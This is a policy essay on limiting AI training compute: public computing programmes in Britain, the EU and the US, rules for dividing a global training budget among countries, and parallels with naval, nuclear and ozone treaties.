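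The next British machine will cost £750 million, and its first part should open in early 2028. The science ministry's *Expression of Interest* (DSIT, 2026) assigns £400 million of that to novel and specialised hardware, mostly for inference. That hardware would help a new developer more with serving customers than with training a model.

The European Union's plan is far bigger, but nothing has been built yet. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that up to seven "gigafactories" would each hold at least 100,000 advanced chips. The EU and its member states would provide up to €10 billion and hope for €20 billion from private investors. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) says only about €1 billion had been committed when bidding opened in July. Bids closed on 12 November. CDE Almería, a European documentation centre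 in Spain, expects awards by early 2027 and construction to begin that year.

The whole plan would cost about $34 billion, slightly less than a single one-gigawatt data centre.

### Public capacity in training runs

The table uses the earlier runs-per-year formula at 40% utilisation. It assumes the gigafactories' chips are H100s, which understates their computing power because they will be newer and faster.

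| Computing | H100-equivalents | Runs a year at 10^24 | At 10^25 | At 10^27 | Share of OpenAI's 2025 fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot machines of 2024, if AI had used them all year | 5,000 | 63 | 6.3 | 0.06 | 0.3% |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 69 | 6.9 | 0.07 | 0.3% |
| One gigafactory | 100,000 | 1,260 | 126 | 1.3 | 6% |
| Seven gigafactories | 700,000 | 8,800 | 880 | 8.8 | 40% |
| OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 | 1,740,000 | 22,000 | 2,200 | 22 | 100% |

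These counts overstate what the public machines could support, since a developer also needs computing for experiments. If a developer's total computing is 4.4 to 10.4 times that of its final training run, as at MiniMax and OpenAI, Isambard-AI could support between 7 and 16 developers that each release one model a year with a final run of 10^24 FLOP. It could support about one if the final run took 10^25 FLOP, and a single final run of 10^27 FLOP would take it more than fourteen years.

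A fixed budget also pays for fewer models as the cap rises. At late November's rental price, €10 billion would pay for all the research computing behind more than 500 models at 10^24, between 54 and 125 at 10^25, and about one at 10^27. Public computing could therefore support enough developers to make up a market under either of the lower caps. Under Aguirre's cap, a government would have to put all the money into one or two projects, and owning them might then make as much sense as funding them.

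The 40% figure for the gigafactories will also be out of date before they open. If OpenAI's fleet keeps doubling every nine months, as the world's AI computing capacity does, it will be sixteen times as large by the end of 2028. Seven hundred thousand H100s would then equal 2.5% of it. Newer chips might multiply that share several times, but Europe would still be able to run far fewer experiments than one American company.

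### What grants have produced

Grants usually go to many small projects. British companies can apply for up to 20,000 GPU-hours through the quickest route, enough to run about nine chips for three months. The largest grants in the UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) were 1.4 million GPU-hours each, out of 8 million in total. A grant of that size is enough for two training runs at MIRI's cap, or a fifth of a run at 10^25 FLOP. If a developer also had to do its experiments within the grant, its final run could use only 2 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

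The call offers computing but no money. For a small company developing a product, the grant can cover at most 45% of the project's costs. If the government values an hour of computing at $2.95, the full 1.4 million hours are worth $4.1 million, and the company has to spend another $5 million of its own. Officials may also pause a project to make room for urgent national work, which would be a problem for a company with a launch date.

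Demand is much greater than supply. In three months, a separate British programme for start-ups received over 200 applications for a total of more than 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI can supply about 48 million hours in a year. The government responded by doubling the start-ups' share. Applicants tend to ask for more than they need when computing is free, so the total isn't a reliable measure of how much good projects could use. Still, some of the applicants want to build frontier models.

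The known results are mostly scientific. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes 5,000 hours of computing time for the Nobel laureate David Baker's work and tests of compressed language models by doctoral students in Utah. The first 35 projects, listed in the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*, ranged from studying the security of language models to finding agricultural pests. In Britain, DSIT's example is Astronomical AI, a small company that used Isambard-AI to train tools for diagnosing lung cancer and planning radiotherapy. This work is useful, and Astronomical AI's tools may well become a competitive product in their own field, but none of this work is a general-purpose model that could take customers from OpenAI or Anthropic.

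That is weak evidence against grants as a remedy, because reviewers chose these projects for their scientific value and gave most of them far too little computing to train a leading model. Small grants could still help newcomers discover better methods. The quickest British route provides about eight H100s, and eight were enough for half of the improvements in Barnett's study.

Britain could soon have better evidence. It chose partly by lottery among good applications to its open access call, and planned a ballot for a smaller programme of cloud credits if too many companies applied. Winners and losers of a lottery should be alike on average, so comparing their products and revenue two years later would show what the computing itself contributed. That would be far more useful to a government planning a cap than another count of projects. Unsuccessful applicants to the cloud programme are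 already expected to take part in its evaluation.

### A public developer

A government that wants a competitive general model has to concentrate its computing instead of spreading it across many teams. If 900 teams shared Isambard-AI equally for a year, each would get less than 8% of the compute needed for a 10^24 FLOP training run. A public developer could use the whole machine to train one good model and publish the weights for all 900 teams.

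Two European projects have come close to this design. In 2022 more than a thousand researchers used Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, to train BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters. Training on 366 billion tokens took about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3 had used two years earlier, but BLOOM generally did somewhat worse than GPT-3 in English. It covered 46 human languages, many of which commercial developers had neglected.

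Switzerland's two federal technology institutes and its national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Isambard-AI could complete that run about eleven times a year. The base model roughly matched Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on general language understanding in tests by Apertus's developers. The Llama model was fourteen months older and had used about the same compute.

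DeepSeek-R1 was trained with less compute than Apertus and was much better at mathematics and programming, although its updated version came out several months before Apertus. The gap was partly due to the Swiss team's choices. The team left out websites whose owners had asked AI crawlers to stay away, and it did not use the kind of reinforcement learning that made R1 good at reasoning. But the comparison suggests that a public developer with enough chips for a competitive training run can still lack the methods, data or experienced staff to use them well.

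Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, most rich countries could afford the $91–213 million of research computing needed for each model. The supplier of a public model would have no commercial reason to withdraw it from hospitals and power companies, which could run the weights themselves if a later government stopped supporting it. Salaries may be a harder problem than computing costs, because public pay rarely matches what AI companies offer.

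A free public model would undercut private newcomers, as other open-weight models do, and could undo the effect of grants to start-ups. Governments would have to decide whether they wanted more developers or a good model for everyone.

### Reserved capacity and who gets paid

Industrial consortia will build and run the EU's AI gigafactories, while a joint EU body and member states will buy computing time on them, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform reports that eighteen countries have joined the purchase. ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) lists start-ups, small companies, industry, universities and public authorities among the intended users. If the public share of computing time matched the public share of funding, which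 is one third, seven sites would provide these users with enough computing for about 2,900 training runs of 10^24 FLOP a year.

Britain's cloud credits require no new construction. In its *Cloud access call* (2026), the UK government planned to give around 20 small companies up to £400,000 each to spend with approved providers. At $1.30 to the pound, the maximum grant is $520,000, enough to rent H100s for about a quarter of a training run at MIRI's cap.

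Credits work badly when chips are scarce. Suppose newcomers rent 10,000 chips at $3 an hour each and can get no others. If the government adds $1 per chip-hour, newcomers bid the price up to $4 and still have 10,000 chips, so the subsidy goes to the chips' owners. In practice, newcomers would outbid other customers for some chips, but under MIRI's caps on chip production, a good part of the money could end up with incumbents.

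A law could avoid this by making large owners and users set aside a share of their chips for new developers at a regulated price. Five per cent of the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 is 87,000 H100s, or sixteen Isambard-AIs. That is enough for about 1,100 training runs a year at 10^24 FLOP, or 110 at 10^25. The law would have to specify chips with fast connections, or companies would hand over their oldest, worst-connected ones. Inspectors already monitoring the data centres to enforce a compute cap could check this with little extra work.

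The US government has preferred to work through the market. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), called for a "lean and sustainable" NAIRR operation and better spot and forward markets for computing, so that start-ups do not have to sign long contracts with the largest cloud companies. Such markets suit a low cap because a permitted run needs only a few hundred chips. However, they do not add any chips, and a newcomer still has to pay the market price.

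Nearly every programme buys from large American companies. Isambard-AI uses Nvidia chips, and the European Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. Buying Nvidia chips is less of a problem for competition than renting computing from Microsoft, Google or Amazon. Nvidia sells to newcomers and incumbents alike, while the rent goes to companies that own frontier models or large stakes in the leading developers. GovExec (2026) lists OpenAI and Microsoft, as well as Nvidia, among NAIRR's private partners. A programme that relies on contributions from OpenAI and Microsoft can hardly count on them to support competing developers.

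### What computing time cannot replace

Even with unlimited free chips, a newcomer cannot train above the cap, so it has to wait for better methods before it can match an above-cap model. Its search for those methods speeds up only gradually as it adds chips. Giving all of Isambard-AI to the developer with 8,000 H100s in the earlier comparison would cut its large rival's speed advantage from 7.3 times to 5.8 times.

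New developers given public computing would often run short of data and staff next. NAIRR offers its users scientific datasets and training, which is more than most programmes do, but these don't replace the customer conversations and reinforcement learning tasks that commercial developers have collected over years. Under a cap of 10^24, staff can cost as much as computing, so a newcomer whose government paid only for chips would have to find half or more of its budget elsewhere.

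## Dividing permitted computing among countries

Governments can give their developers computing time only if they can get the chips. The United States has most of the world's AI chips, and its export controls give it a lot of influence over who can buy more. Setting the same FLOP limit in every country would not change how the chips are distributed or reduce that influence.

### Where the chips are

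Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate relies on customs records, which are useful because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 reports. China has about 18% of the chips, but many of them are slow. Huawei's Ascend 910C is about three-quarters as fast as Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's B200 is two and a half times as fast as the H100.

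Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's power supply from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then worked out which chips Huawei could have installed. They put its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 (3% to 12%). Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

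Figures for other countries are rougher, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats those for China as lower bounds. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known major site in operation. Epoch AI also cautions that a chip's location doesn't show who uses it, because customers can rent it from abroad.

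How a uniform cap affects these gaps depends on where it is set. At 40% utilisation, Horinger could finish a run at MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in under nine hours, and Colossus 2 could finish one in well under an hour. Under that cap, China could build the largest legal model about as easily as the United States. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, Horinger would need a year for one run, and Colossus 2 would need less than a month.

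Even with a low cap on the size of each training run, countries would differ greatly in how many runs they could carry out. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three in global top 60* (Liang, 2026) reports that the sixty or so largest sites have 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's AI computing. That implies about 44 million worldwide. If every chip were used only for training, the United States could carry out roughly 400,000 runs a year at 10^24 FLOP and China 56,000.

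American export policy can quickly change how much computing power China has. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. A Chinese negotiator would therefore have good reason to ask for a guaranteed supply of chips as well as a common limit on training.

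### Five ways to divide a yearly budget

Governments could also cap total training compute and give each country a share. Suppose the United States, China, the EU and India agree to a combined limit of 10^27 FLOP a year, enough for 1,000 training runs of 10^24 FLOP each. Horinger alone could perform about that much computation in a year, so chips would not be the constraint.

The table divides the budget under five rules. The first uses Epoch AI's shares of world computing for the United States and China, and assumed shares of 5% for the EU and 1% for India. In the auction, each side is assumed to spend in proportion to the size of its economy. The last rule sets aside a fifth of the budget for the EU and India, split equally, and divides the rest in proportion to present holdings.

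| Rule | United States | China | EU | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present holdings | 818 | 114 | 57 | 11 |
| Population | 95 | 384 | 123 | 398 |
| Equal shares | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Auction | 410 | 260 | 280 | 50 |
| Holdings, with a reserve for latecomers | 655 | 91 | 145 | 109 |

Dividing permitted computing according to what each country already holds is a form of grandfathering. India's 11 runs' worth of computing would cover one or two models a year if its developers split their computing between experiments and final training as OpenAI or MiniMax did. A practical merit of the rule is that countries would have a reason to reveal their chips to inspectors, because they would get runs only for the chips they declared. But it would also reward whichever countries bought the most chips just before the counting date.

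Countries would quarrel early on over whether to count smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Leaving them out would cut China's share from 114 runs to 79 and encourage it to keep them hidden, but counting them would reward it for evading American law.

Dividing runs by population is the easiest rule to defend as fair and probably the hardest to get the United States to sign, since it would lose almost nine-tenths of its runs. Letting countries sell their runs could make up for some of that loss. At $5 million a run, American developers could buy back the 723 they had lost for $3.6 billion a year, a small fraction of OpenAI's computing budget alone, and India would sell 387 for $1.9 billion. At $500 million a run, the American bill would be about $360 billion. Nobody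 knows what the price would be, and it could be high if the budget for permitted computing were tight. Trade would also return training to the countries that did it before, so India would gain money but still have no more than 11 runs.

The size of an equal national share depends on what counts as a nation. If each of the EU's 27 members had its own share, the EU would get 900 of the 1,000 runs and India would get 33.

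An auction would allocate the runs to whoever values them most, and the proceeds could go to poorer countries. If companies bid instead of governments, American developers would probably buy far more than 410 runs, because they have the most revenue. The leading companies might also pay more than a run was worth to them in order to keep it from a rival, so an auction would need to limit how many runs each buyer could win.

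The reserve looks like the best compromise of the five. The United States keeps four-fifths of what it would get under the holdings rule, and India gets almost ten times what it would get under that rule, enough for 10 to 24 models a year. Governments would have to stop foreign companies from obtaining reserved runs through local subsidiaries, and decide when a latecomer no longer needed help.

Latecomers might also struggle to use their share at home. In a World Bank study, *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) modelled 85 countries and found that the cost of producing AI computing varied by only 12–20%, because everyone pays about the same for hardware. Buyers' doubts about a country's regulation, finance or politics could easily outweigh the savings from cheap electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that speed of construction mattered most. They ranked India fifth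 among countries as places to build, and it would rise to second if it could finish projects a year sooner. India could instead carry out its permitted runs in a rented data centre abroad, but the host government might cut it off.

### The Council and the countries outside it

MIRI's draft does not give countries shares of permitted computing. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would govern the limits on everyone. Scher and colleagues say the Council could later admit other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development, but they want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly.

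The two founders, the United States and China, would have a strong reason to keep the membership very small. With only two members, each could veto exceptions to the training cap, because approval requires two-thirds of the votes. If they admitted even one more country, two votes would be enough, and either founder could be outvoted unless the founders kept a special veto.

The parties would stop selling AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out. Under Article I, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Sanctions and visa bans could follow, and as a last resort the parties could disrupt a dangerous project themselves. A country that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The offer includes no fixed number of chips or runs, so members would rely on the Council's goodwill.

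Scher and colleagues want all countries to join because the danger could come from any of them. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### One laboratory for everyone

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to build advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else, fund the laboratory together and share the benefits. Companies could still build narrow systems below the limit.

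A single shared laboratory would remove the race between countries, since nobody outside it could lawfully compete with it. It could stop for two years to investigate a problem without losing its place to a rival. But its members would still need rules for voting, for hiring, and for how much each country could use the model, and the choices are much the same as those in the table. A member with 5% of the votes might have little more influence over the laboratory than it has over OpenAI now. The host country could also seize the model.

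The main safety objection is that a dangerous system is just as dangerous when an international body builds it. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including international bodies, knows how to make very advanced AI share human values. The objection is sound if the laboratory starts a large training run straight away, but weaker if the laboratory has permission to exceed the cap and waits until it has good evidence of safety. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored AI project among the possible conditions for ending the halt they propose, so their disagreement with MAGIC is partly about timing.

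### What earlier agreements gave each country

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited how much battleship tonnage each power could keep. The United States and Britain got 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Many Japanese naval officers objected because they wanted 70% of the American figure, not 60%. American codebreakers had read Japan's instructions to its delegates, so the American side knew how far Japan would give way. Japan won a promise that the United States and Britain would build no new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. France resented having the same allowance as Italy. Battleship building fell sharply, but in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

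The treaty's rule for cruisers is a closer parallel to a training compute cap. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could have. The powers responded by building cruisers up to the permitted size, until Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit total cruiser tonnage in 1930. If each training run were capped, developers would probably train models up to the cap, and the country with the most chips could train the most models of that size.

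The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 used a date instead of a ratio. Only the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 could keep their weapons, and they promised to negotiate towards disarmament. India called the treaty discriminatory and never signed it, and neither did Israel or Pakistan. All three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined the treaty, then left and built its own. The treaty still has 191 parties and probably prevented many other countries from building nuclear weapons.

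India's later treatment weakens the threat of exclusion. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology agreed to trade with India for civilian purposes, although it had tested weapons and remained outside the NPT. A large country that refused to join an AI agreement might expect a similar concession if it held out long enough. Four new nuclear states in half a century is also a fairly good record for the NPT, but a similar record would be less reassuring for AI. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built outside their agreement would be about as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

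The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gave latecomers better terms. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person a year could delay their cuts by ten years. China and India still refused to join, objecting that they would have to pay for a problem that rich countries had caused. In 1990 the parties created a fund to cover the extra costs, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified it, and production of most of the chemicals has almost stopped.

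An AI agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol's fund more easily than its ten-year delay. A country that kept using refrigerants for ten more years added a little to a slow global problem, but one allowed to exceed a training cap for ten years might build the system the cap was meant to prevent. It would be safer to offer extra training runs below the cap and money to pay for them. Paying for all the research computing behind one 10^24 FLOP model a year in each of 100 countries would cost $0.9–2.1 billion annually at late November's rental prices. That wouldn't fully compensate a country that wanted to build a far more capable AI, because nothing below the cap would replace it, whereas Montreal's members could switch to substitutes for the banned chemicals.

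The only attempt so far to ration AI chips by country was an export rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The United States and 18 close allies could have as many chips as they liked, while China, Russia and about twenty other countries could have almost none. Most other countries, including India and Malta, each had the same basic allowance, equal to about 50,000 H100s until the end of 2027. Small orders did not count towards the allowance, and approved companies or governments that signed agreements with Washington could get more.

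Nvidia and Oracle objected that the rule would push customers towards Chinese suppliers. The European Commission objected because only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the favoured group, and Poland was among those left out. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It complained that the rule had demoted dozens of countries to second-tier status, and it turned to deals with individual governments, such as that of the United Arab Emirates.

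The allowance would have mattered little under a strict training cap. Fifty thousand H100s could complete about 630 runs a year at 10^24 FLOP, but a single run at 10^27 would take them 19 months. The rule failed politically before it was tested in practice, so it provides little evidence about whether national chip limits can be enforced. Its failure does suggest that an allocation written by one government lasts only as long as that government supports it, and that even friendly countries will resist being put in a lower class.

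### Whether outsiders would join

Most small countries would probably join an agreement to limit training compute. They have no frontier developers to lose, and they need foreign chips, which the United States and China would not sell them if they refused. Scher and colleagues are fairly confident that a determined American and Chinese coalition could get nearly every country to join.

A few countries could bargain for much more. The Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, Taiwan makes most of the chips, and South Korea makes much of their memory. The export controls would not work without these three countries. India has a large market, nuclear weapons and a long record of refusing treaties that put it in a lower class. A Montreal-style offer of money and reserved runs, plus a seat on the Council, seems more likely to persuade India than sanctions alone.

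Chips also get past export controls. Epoch AI found trade records consistent with about $3 billion worth of chips reaching China through Malaysia. The 660,000 H100-equivalents already smuggled into China could fill about 2,000 clusters, each able to finish a run at 10^24 FLOP in three months. MIRI's proposed inspections would be far stricter than today's controls, but the lower the cap, the fewer smuggled chips an outsider needs to break it. This is a reason to offer countries incentives to join willingly.

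### Disputes between the two largest powers

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal, sets out how chips should shift between countries but gives much less detail on how governments would settle disagreements over what to train. This is the first complaint in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a LessWrong essay. In the plan's scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until China gives in. The general rule is that countries ban whatever a majority of them, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers unsafe.

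The critic replies that people sign agreements to avoid settling every dispute by strength, and points to the World Trade Organization's procedure for trade disputes. The lack of a procedure matters more in Plan A because each side could destroy the other's data centres. The warning about AI might come from a panel of experts who disagree, whereas radar can show that a nuclear attack has begun. The critic doubts that any procedure would suit both powers, since neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

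One of Plan A's authors answered that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. The author thought open research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even if countries had to work out each dispute without a set procedure. That may be true for the United States and China, but it is less reassuring for India or Brazil, which have little bargaining power, because the two largest powers could settle a question at their expense. Another commenter similarly argued that those who hold the power can always agree to shut everyone else out.

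A written default for disputes would help. Under MIRI's draft, no run above the cap can proceed if the Council deadlocks. Plan A could likewise suspend a disputed method until both governments accepted it. That would be the safer default, but it would let either power block a method that a third country needed to catch up. A panel with members from other countries could hear complaints about such blocks within a fixed time, though the two powers would have to agree in advance to accept its rulings.

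China might not want the deal. The critic puts the American lead in models at perhaps eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else, so its leaders may not believe that they are about to lose. Plan A's reply is that whichever side is falling behind has more reason to want a deal, so the United States would become the keener partner if China caught up. The chip figures suggest that China is falling further behind in computing, which should make it more willing to accept a cap that limits everyone to training runs China can easily carry out. The widening gap also means that the United States would give up more by accepting the cap.
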